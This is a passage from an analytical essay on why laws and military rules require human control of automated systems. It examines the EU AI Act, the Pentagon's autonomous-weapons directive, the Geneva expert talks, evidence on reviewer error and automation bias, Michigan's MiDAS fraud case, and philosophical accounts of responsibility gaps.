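The first aim has a firm basis in the Act, since non-discrimination is a fundamental right. The other two have a weaker basis, because the Act does not directly regulate liability and Article 14 does not mention empathy. It may therefore be unfair to fault the Act for only partly achieving them. But careful readers can attribute all three aims to Article 14, which supports the view that the article's own aim is too broad to guide design. Corrêa and colleagues also noticed that the Act does not give protecting people's autonomy,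 their right to determine their own lives, as a purpose of human oversight, although much of the literature does.

### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The AI Act exempts military systems. The best-known national rule for autonomous weapons is the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

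The drafters avoided the word "control". In a 2018 paper for the UN talks in Geneva, the US government explained that human judgment requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require manual control of it. The government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of a single weapon.

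The directive does not specify how much judgment is required, but it is fairly definite about its purpose, which is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". In these, a weapon strikes people or objects its commander did not mean to attack, or causes unacceptable harm to bystanders. Weapons must therefore pass realistic tests. They must also finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or get an operator's input. Senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

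Under the directive, the human is there mainly to make sure that the weapon does what its commander wants, within the law. This is a clear safety purpose, but it would allow a weapon that finds and kills people by itself, as long as it reliably killed the intended people. The directive does not address the objection that machines should not choose which people die.

Even the directive's basic terms are in dispute. People could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means while the Pentagon was pushing to put AI into weapons. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposed updating the definitions rather than overhauling them.

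### What the Geneva draft wanted control for

The convention behind the Geneva talks works by consensus, so any of its 128 member states can block a decision. In 2023 the members asked a Group of Governmental Experts to draw up "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons within three years, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft as the talks went on.

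The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states explicitly that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law, in particular the law of war. It then lists measures that states should take. A human must assess the legal obligations, with "due regard for ethical considerations". Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system must not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, and either somebody must be able to deactivate it in time or it must be able to disable itself. None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike, as Article 36's 2013 proposal nearly did.

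A later part of the draft adds a second purpose. It includes understandable interfaces, instructions and training "to promote human responsibility and accountability" and to reduce the risk of unintended engagements. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed this part but insisted that meaningful responsibility requires meaningful human control. Panama's delegate made both arguments at the group's last session. She said that the rules on distinguishing civilians, proportionality and care in attack need human reasoning, and that human control is also necessary to establish who would be legally responsible for a war crime.

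The draft does not settle why compliance with the law needs a human, but it allows two answers. One is that machines cannot yet apply the rules well enough, in which case better machines would weaken the requirement. The other is that the law applies only to people. The draft notes that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". If that is the reason, a human would still be needed however much the technology improved.

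### An argument about word order

At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September 2026, delegates argued over whether to replace "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript and not an official record, shows that some of them thought the change mattered a lot.

Israel supported the change because it thought the old wording invited people to read the phrase as requiring human control throughout the weapon's operation. Humans might instead exercise judgment through the system's design and settings, the planning of the mission and the decision to switch the weapon on. The United Kingdom, whose minister had promised in 2013 that weapons would always be under human control, agreed with the change. Its delegate argued that human mechanisms are only some of the controls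 that may be needed, and that what matters is human judgment in applying the law. Portugal had said that control must be inherently human. Greece preferred the old wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people should keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout the operation. Its delegate said this seemed to contradict the notion of autonomy and would be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. The objection is sound for missile defence but weaker for a drone that searches for hours, and a rule could treat the two differently.

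The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) took a middle position. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. But its delegate said humans must control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because existing law already requires them to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. This standard makes it easier to judge how much control is enough than "appropriate" does. If a commander can't foresee what a weapon will hit in a given area over a given time, the area is too large or the time too long.

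Delegates also disagreed about whether the listed measures were duties. Canada did not regard them as obligations that must all be met. Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" might turn essential safeguards into options. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC warned that diluting the safeguards further could make them meaningless.

### What the experts agreed, and what they cut

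The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. It seems to have chosen the wording "control and human judgment", since Türkiye used that order when it stated its understanding of the text for the record that evening. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the phrase created no legal standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct human control.

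Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) credits the report with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But the group, which wants a treaty, also says that Russia, the United States and others weakened the text. It lost its references to ethical considerations, to the design and development of weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A working paper from the ICRC (2026) had defended those last four requirements only days earlier as a way to put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

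That last cut matters most for the question of purpose, because a state that wanted human control for moral reasons, beyond what the law of war demands, could have cited the deleted words. Without them, the agreed purpose is legal compliance, along with responsibility. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), a commentary on the report, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the national positions give reason to ask whether states agree.

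### Four positions and a postponed decision

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the transcript of a September preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with the law of war. He also said that states should decide its form for themselves, that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that autonomous weapons have big advantages. Russia thus agrees with the treaty's supporters about one purpose of control but rejects any common standard for it.

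The United States also holds that existing law is enough and favours voluntary norms, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint. This fits its directive, which lets the military decide how much human judgment is needed.

The ICRC wants binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, for reasons that go beyond its legal argument about effects. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly appealed for a treaty. Guterres called the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). Someone could accept that view and still allow machines to attack radar stations or incoming missiles.

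Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that want a binding treaty. Austria's delegate said in September that humans must always remain in control, and warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law. Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that, before the November conference, the seven states had called for 25 days of negotiation and a draft treaty in 2027. A Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee proposed giving the talks until 2028.

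The conference approved neither plan for treaty negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the members gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the conference decides by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to block it. Switzerland, which presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the result and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

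| Text | Human involvement it requires | Purpose it states | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, or human intervention afterwards | Safeguarding rights, freedoms and legitimate interests | Whether the human is there to catch errors, give reasons or hear the person |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Mostly human intervention after the decision, if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it | Much the same as the GDPR | What "meaningful" means; a minister may decide for particular cases |
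| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers who can understand, override and stop the system; two people to confirm a biometric match | Reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Which rights oversight serves, and what to do if it makes a system less safe |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Avoiding unintended engagements | How much judgment is appropriate |
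| Geneva experts' report (2026) | "Control and human judgment", directly or indirectly | Compliance with the law, and responsibility | Whether the measures are duties, whether the rules will bind, and why compliance needs a human |

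## Does human control make automated decisions safer?

The main laws and military rules state safety more clearly than any other purpose of human control. Davidovic's test for this purpose is purely empirical, in that a human should be part of the process only where that actually works better. She expected people to help where they are better than the machine at some part of the task, where context matters and is hard to model, or where the surroundings may change unpredictably. In 2023, she gave recognising objects as an example of something people did better "for now".

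Few people would reject this test, but applying it means counting the reviewer's mistakes as well as the machine's.

### The errors a reviewer adds

Suppose an AI system decides whether each of 1,000 scans shows a tumour and gets 100 wrong. A doctor checks every scan and corrects half of the errors, which leaves 50. But the doctor also overturns some of the 900 right answers. If the doctor overturns 10% of them, that adds 90 new errors, for a total of 140, which is more than the 100 the AI made alone. If the doctor overturns only 2%, that adds 18, for a total of 68.

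Now suppose a better system gets only 10 of the 1,000 wrong. The same doctor still corrects half of the errors and overturns 2% of the right answers. This fixes 5 errors but adds about 20, so the total rises from 10 to about 25. It rises because the doctor now has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to overturn.

In general, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *h* the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of its right answers that the reviewer overturns. After review the error rate is *e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. That is lower than *e* only if

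*e*·*h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

For a reviewer who corrects half of the errors, the condition gives these limits:

| AI's error rate | Share of right answers the reviewer can overturn before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% |

The condition treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. A missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary second scan. In the example with the better system, review would still be worthwhile if the 5 errors it fixed were, on average, more than four times as harmful as the 20 it added. Similarly, Amoroso and Tamburrini's "fail-safe actor" could be worth having even with a weapon that makes few mistakes, as long as the mistakes the person prevents are much worse than those the person adds.

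### Experiments on people and AI together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023 that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is fairly close to having a human in the loop. On average, the combination did better than people alone but slightly worse (by 0.23 standard deviations) than whichever of the two was better alone.

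The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone.

One team's work in that collection shows both results. The team used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and people with the AI 69%. Adding people to the AI therefore raised errors from 270 to 310 per 1,000 reviews. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%, so adding people cut errors from 270 to 100 per 1,000 pictures. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good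 at knowing when to distrust the machine, which fits these results.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, did the same for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the data. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but again did worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone, by 0.35. The second figure bears on Davidovic's test, but it rests on much less evidence, since only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI by itself. The agents may also have misread some papers without anyone noticing, since people checked only 30 papers at each stage.

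The 2026 analysis also found that AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decision tasks, which are the kind of task most human oversight concerns. The two were closer on creative tasks.

Results differ so much between experiments that neither average can settle a particular case. Working with AI is also not quite the same as overseeing it. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model to consult and some without. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, while the model alone scored 16 points above the physicians who worked without it. The physicians were using the model as a reference, and nobody had asked them to check its diagnoses. The trial shows that people can gain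 very little from having better answers available, but it doesn't measure how well they would catch bad ones.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) objects more broadly that controlled studies of oversight mostly give people artificial checking tasks and use proxy measures of success. A volunteer who sorts hotel reviews for an hour doesn't have a loan officer's training or reasons to care.

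*Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (ASU News, 2026) describes a field experiment on loan decisions with a more encouraging result: human evaluators and a lending algorithm together outperformed either alone. The researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main signals behind the algorithm's assessment. Evaluators who saw them did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they chose better when to disagree. In terms of the condition above, *h* rose, *f* fell, or both.

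### Automation bias

Automation bias, or trusting the machine too readily, keeps *h* low. It leads to omission errors, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which a person follows the system's advice although other evidence contradicts it.

The clearest measurement of commission errors comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product, and used a standard scale to rate how suspicious each image looked. To build trust, the first 10 suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

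| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is *h*, and *f* is 100% minus the middle column. This AI was wrong on 30% of the last 40 images. At that error rate, very experienced radiologists would cut its errors slightly, from 300 to about 287 per 1,000, while inexperienced ones would raise them to about 383. If the AI were wrong only 10% of the time and the radiologists behaved the same way, even the very experienced ones would roughly double its errors.

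This calculation uses a strict standard, because it counts choosing a neighbouring point on the scale as an error even though that might make no difference to the patient. The trust-building was also deliberate, and radiologists who knew a product's real record might behave differently. Even so, experience reduced the problem considerably but did not eliminate it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice pushed diagnostic accuracy well below the baseline. The same review notes that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and those are often the outputs for which a second opinion would be useful.

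Offices have the same problem as clinics. In *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, Charette retells a case from the US veterans' department. The department's automated system for rating disabilities gave much higher benefits than a human rater would have approved, but staff overrode only 2% of its 1.4 million ratings.

### Losing vigilance

Automation bias can affect even someone who looks at a case carefully. People also stop looking carefully, especially when the machine is good. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (a July 2026 paper) cites an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

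Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found something similar in an online fact-checking experiment. People put in less effort when the AI was confident, but they also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgment. Warning reviewers not to trust the AI too much may therefore make them put in more effort but give its predictions even less weight.

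Effort alone is not enough either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, which would have looked like diligent oversight to an observer, but they never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although how often they found the defects varied a lot.

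Human checking is difficult partly because it is dull. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, small groups of computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each. Many regraded everything and found this frustrating and ineffective. These were experts in a single short session, whereas an official may have to do such work every day for years.

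### Oversight as government policy

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared evidence of this kind with 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some require meaningful human input. All assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green found that most research contradicts this.

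The evidence covers both halves of the condition. London police who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct about three times as often as they were, so *h* was low. American judges often override risk-assessment software, but they tend to detain people it recommended releasing. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Green therefore doubts that the power to override, which most definitions of meaningful oversight require, improves decisions by itself.

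A judge who detains someone against the software's advice isn't necessarily making an error, because the software may predict only whether a defendant will be arrested again, and the judge has other things to weigh. The gap between Black and white defendants with the same score is harder to excuse. One exception to the general picture is that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the tool's mistakes.

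Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make faulty software easier to adopt, because a human's presence reassures everyone, and shift blame onto front-line staff. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, in sentencing, partly because judges could overrule it. An online experiment with 292 people by Sele and Chugunova, in *Putting a human in the loop*, supports the claim about reassurance. Letting people adjust an algorithm's recommendations made them more willing to use it but made the resulting decisions less accurate.

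Green argues that an algorithm that needs frequent overrides should be repaired or abandoned. Before an agency starts using an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and win public approval. This turns Davidovic's test into a procedure and puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that human oversight helps.

### Michigan's fraud findings

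The Michigan unemployment system, MiDAS, is the best-known case in which human review seems to have made a large difference. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The state charged penalties of up to 400% of the disputed sum, and people lost homes and went bankrupt. In January 2024, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

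The often-quoted figure that 93% of the fully automated findings were wrong comes from an early review of only some of the cases, which Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. It does not belong beside the 44% for cases with human review, which comes from the completed review of August 2017. In Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), the figures are:

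| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

So the real gap is 85% against 44%, which is still large. But nobody assigned cases to investigators at random, so the two groups may have differed from the start. According to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a summary of a federal appeal ruling, the software issued a fraud finding when somebody failed to return a questionnaire or ticked certain answers on it. If most of these cases stayed with the computer, that group would have contained the weakest accusations regardless of what the investigators did.

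Suppose instead that the groups had started out equally bad, with 85% of accusations false. To bring that down to 44% without dropping any real fraud, investigators would have had to clear about 86% of the falsely accused, far more than the radiologists managed. This is possible, because investigators can telephone someone to ask questions, which radiologists can't do when reading a mammogram. But it seems likely that the groups differed to begin with.

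The figures are also incomplete because the review covered only cases that ended in a penalty. It doesn't show how many people investigators cleared, or how many of those had cheated. The agency counted a finding as wrong if there had been no intent to defraud, and in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to. Human judgment was promising here because a person can ask about intent, which is hard to capture on a form.

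MiDAS was so inaccurate that it is a poor test of human review. When 85% of accusations are false, someone who rejected every accusation without reading it would make far fewer errors than the computer. Reviewers did improve matters, but switching the system off would have done so too. The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings in 2015.

### Defences too fast for approval

Unlike Michigan's agency, a warship under missile attack does not have time to check each case. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, used ship self-defence to argue that a human in the loop sometimes makes things worse in practice. The American Aegis system can track and engage more than 100 targets at once. Requiring a person to approve each shot would introduce a kind of error that the condition above leaves out, because a correct approval can still come too late to stop the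 missile.

The commander still has a good deal of control over Aegis, but exercises it earlier. Aegis has four levels of autonomy, and the commander chooses rules, called "doctrines", based on where the ship is and what it may meet. These rules can allow the machine to act alone against one kind of threat and require a human decision for another.

This shows only that approval can't be what makes fast defences safe, not that they are safe without it. The Patriot battery that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 was also a defence against fast threats. If nobody can check the shot, safety depends on the settings, the testing and the decision to switch the system on. A mistake in any of these may kill people before anyone can react.

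### Tuning the display

Davidovic also made a subtler argument, which applies even when the operator has plenty of time and a good explanation of the machine's output. She took a US programme called CODE, in which one person supervises a group of drones. That person draws the box in which the drones search, confirms each target and approves the plan of attack, so there seem to be three points of real control. But the military tests such a system with its operators in place. The argument then runs as follows:

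1. When people and machine together perform badly in tests, developers change something.
2. Often they change how the system presents its data, or how operators learn to read it, rather than the targeting software.
3. They continue until operators reliably reach what the developers regard as the right outcome, which usually means agreeing with the machine.
4. By the time the system enters service, the operator's agreement is partly a product of the design, so it is doubtful how much control the operator has.

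She imagined a program that identifies targets better than people do. In tests, the staff distrust it whenever a legitimate target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't one. The developers then remove the misleading detail from the screen, and the staff accept the program's correct judgments.

The argument is a strong objection to calling this *control*, but a weaker one on safety grounds, because the change worked by the developers' own measure. Operators overturned fewer right answers, so *f* fell. Not all tuning is suspicious, either. For example, a pilot whose altimeter is easier to read will agree with it more often and is no less in control of the plane.

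The developers in her example removed evidence that an operator may need. If the object beside a target is one day a real school bus, an operator who can no longer see it can't object. Tuning of this kind lowers *f* in the situations that the developers tested, but it may lower *h* in those they didn't, where the operator was most likely to be useful, and they won't see that loss in their test results. Developers could guard against this by including cases in which the machine is wrong and checking that operators still refuse. Davidovic offers no data on how often developers do this or how much tuning happens in weapons programmes, so her argument doesn't establish how large the risk is.

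### Unusual situations and mass failures

Defenders of human control can reply that average accuracy is the wrong measure. Most experiments use cases much like those the software was built for. People may do better than software in unusual cases, as when Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be false, and a test on a hundred ordinary mammograms would not show this.

The reply is sound in principle, and Davidovic's own list of cases where humans help includes unexpected changes. But it assumes that a person who has spent months approving ordinary outputs will notice the strange one, and the evidence on vigilance casts doubt on that. Automation can also erode the skill the person would need. The argument is stronger for people who still do the work regularly than for people who only watch.

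A stronger reply is that software repeats its mistakes, so one fault can affect many cases at once. The arithmetic treats errors as separate events that a reviewer fixes one at a time. But anyone at the Michigan agency who understood why unanswered questionnaires were turning into fraud findings, and had enough authority, could have stopped thousands of those findings.

To estimate the possible gain, take the better AI from the earlier example, where review adds about 15 errors to every 1,000 decisions. Suppose a data feed breaks and the AI starts getting half of its answers wrong. A reviewer who notices after 100 cases and halts the system prevents about 450 errors in that batch of 1,000, provided that staff decide the remaining cases correctly by hand. That is about as many errors as review adds over 30 ordinary batches. If such breakdowns happen more than once for every 30 ordinary batches,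 the reviewer prevents more errors than review adds.

Still, noticing a breakdown doesn't require a person to approve every decision. Someone could monitor the overall error rate or check a sample, without interfering with correct decisions. Noticing a breakdown also isn't enough to stop it. Charette reports that the agency kept defending MiDAS despite internal warnings, while 64% of the system's fraud claims were under review or had been overturned on appeal. People had found the error, but those with the power to stop it did not want to, and the agency was collecting a great deal of money from the penalties.

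### Better-designed oversight

Much of the unfavorable evidence comes from one arrangement, in which the machine produces a complete answer and a person then accepts or changes it. Other arrangements may work better. The 2026 meta-analysis found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this is a correlation across studies that differed in many other ways. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. Agarwal and colleagues propose a method for deciding which cases to automate and when to show a person the AI's prediction, so that people spend their effort where it helps.

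Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, used the theory of computation to describe such differences. In "trivial monitoring", a person can only stop the machine. In "endpoint action", the machine does its part and then a person finishes the job. In "involved interaction", the two go back and forth, possibly many times. They argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety because the person has more chances to spot a problem before it reaches the output. However, more exchanges also create more opportunities for automation bias, and the mathematics can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

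A common proposal is to have the machine explain its output, but the results are mixed. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong answers more, and the 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations had no significant effect on performance. The 2026 meta-analysis found that people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its output. The loan experiment may show why the results differ. Its explanations were useful because they let evaluators see when the algorithm's reasons did not fit together, which reviewers cannot do when an explanation only makes an answer sound plausible.

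The reviewer's organisation also matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that overseers know they may override the system, train on cases where it is known to be wrong, and face no career penalty for slowing things down. *Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three increasingly demanding goals: taking over when the system fails, catching individual errors, and having the human and the system perform better together than either could alone. It also recommends layers of oversight, so that oversight does not depend entirely on the person who sees each output.

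An organisation can find out whether its own reviewers help by mixing in cases whose answers it already knows, some that the AI got wrong and some that it got right. The AI's wrong answers are used to estimate *h* and its right answers to estimate *f*. It is harder to get enough of these cases. If an AI errs in 1% of cases, a doctor who corrects half of the errors does more harm than good if she overturns more than about 5 in every 1,000 right answers. A few dozen scans would be too few to distinguish a doctor who overturns 5 in every 1,000 from one who overturns 20, and the trial has to grow as the AI improves.

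## Does human control ensure that someone is responsible?

Human control may be worth having if it leaves somebody responsible for decisions, even if it doesn't make those decisions safer. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when an automated system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

### How a responsibility gap arises

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004, with learning machines in mind. As Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, summarise it, the argument goes roughly like this:

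1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person could, to some extent, predict and control what caused it.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour in response to data, so the people who make and use it may be unable to predict or control what it does.
3. When such a machine causes harm, there may therefore be nobody whom it is fair to blame.

Later writers extended the second step to systems that have stopped learning but are too complex or opaque for anyone to predict.

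In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the worry to autonomous weapons (described in Veluwenkamp 2022). He argued that fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates: the people who designed and programmed the weapon, the officer who sent it out, and the machine itself. He rejected all three, because the programmers cannot foresee every choice of a machine built to choose for itself, the officer does not pick the targets, and punishing a machine makes no sense. He concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

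The step about the officer is the weakest. Someone who launches an unpredictable weapon near a village risks other people's lives, and it is fair to blame them for that. Wood (2026) compares this to firing a gun blindly into the air. The shooter is grossly negligent because they have full control over the gun, even though they can't control where the bullets land. So unpredictability excuses people only if they had no good reason to expect it, or took reasonable care and were unlucky.

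Even then the blame may not match the harm. The officer near the village is to blame for recklessness, but a war crime usually requires intent or knowledge, as Amoroso and Tamburrini pointed out.

Veluwenkamp also separates two worries that people often confuse. One is that nobody is responsible. The other is that somebody is, but nobody can find out who, perhaps because hundreds of people worked on the system. Good records can help with the second worry but not the first.

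### What "responsible" can mean

Davidovic warned that different kinds of responsibility may need different kinds of control. She separated legal from moral responsibility, and divided the moral kind into blameworthiness, liability to punishment and liability to defensive harm, which is harm that people may inflict to stop a threat. If a drone is attacking soldiers, for example, whether they can justly shoot the technician operating it is a different question from whether the technician deserves blame.

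Responsibility can also concern future harm. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use "active responsibility" to mean the ability to meet one's obligations to prevent harm. They list it alongside culpability and two kinds of accountability. The first kind is the ability to explain a system's behaviour to other people in general, and the second is an official's ability to explain it to a public body.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to read scans and chooses a manager by lottery to answer for the program's mistakes. The assignment is clear but arbitrary, and whether it works depends on what the hospital wants it to achieve.

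| Kind of responsibility | What people want to know | Is drawing lots enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability to pay | Who compensates the patient? | Yes, if the manager has the money or insurance |
| Criminal guilt | Whom may a court punish? | No. It usually takes knowledge, intention, and the capacity and opportunity to act |
| Moral blame | Who did wrong? | No |
| Active responsibility | Who must prevent the next mistake? | Only if the manager also gets the knowledge and power to do so |
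| Accountability | Who can say why the program missed the tumour? | Only if the manager can get at the reasons |

Davidovic allowed that an arbitrary assignment might be enough, but also thought that the responsible person should probably have enough of an explanation to form a justified belief about the system's output. Without one, that person might never be justified in using the system and, on some accounts, could not be morally blamed for a bad result even if clearly assigned responsibility for it, because their ignorance would not be their fault.

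Giving someone the final say is not enough either. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses a case devised by Kevin Baum and colleagues. Herbert, a human resources executive, decides whom his company hires. He rejects April because the company's software recommends rejecting her. The software is biased against Black women, but Herbert has good reason to trust it because it is accredited, and he cannot see how it reached its recommendation.

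If Herbert had rejected April out of his own prejudice, he would have been to blame, could have been asked to explain himself, and would have shown what he values. With the software, none of this holds, even though he is a human in the loop with full authority to decide otherwise. He does not know that he is discriminating, he cannot explain why the software marked April down, and the bias is not his.

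The verdict depends on this being a single case. If Herbert had followed the software for a year and rejected nearly every Black woman who applied, he would have had evidence of the bias, and the system's accreditation would be a much weaker excuse.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known philosophical theory of meaningful human control addresses this problem. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) asked what control people need over such systems to avoid unreasonable risks and remain responsible for the results. They therefore stated a purpose for control, and most of their theory's content comes from the part about responsibility.

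It builds on "guidance control", an idea that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed in the debate about free will. They held that people can be responsible for actions that have causes, as long as the process that led to the action meets two conditions.

- **The process responds to reasons.** Given a strong reason to act differently, the person would recognise it and act on it in a wide enough range of circumstances. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see that a stranger in the street needs help and still be unable to go outside. This person recognises the reason but cannot act on it.
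- **The process is the person's own.** A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but they are somebody else's. By contrast, a person who knowingly settles a question by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin, and cannot blame it for the result.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and turn these requirements into two conditions for meaningful human control.

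**Tracking** requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system tracks something only if its output would change when that thing changed, and would not change merely because something irrelevant did. A system can get the right result without tracking the right thing. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by detecting snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

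**Tracing** requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

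Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and to accept responsibility for its use. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. The necessary knowledge and sense of responsibility both exist, but in different people, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap.

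An order that makes a general responsible for an autonomous weapon does not give the general the knowledge needed to decide whether to use it, and getting that knowledge would take a lot of work. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, listed what a general would have to consider first, including whether the weapon can obey the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

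The theory does not require anyone to approve each attack, or even to watch it. Perhaps oddly, it also implies that a commander who knows a weapon cannot tell soldiers from civilians, and uses it in an unlawful attack for military advantage, has meaningful human control over it. The weapon does what the commander wants, and the commander is plainly guilty. Control of this kind would meet the theory's aim of securing responsibility but do nothing for its other aim, safety.

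### A car that brakes when told to

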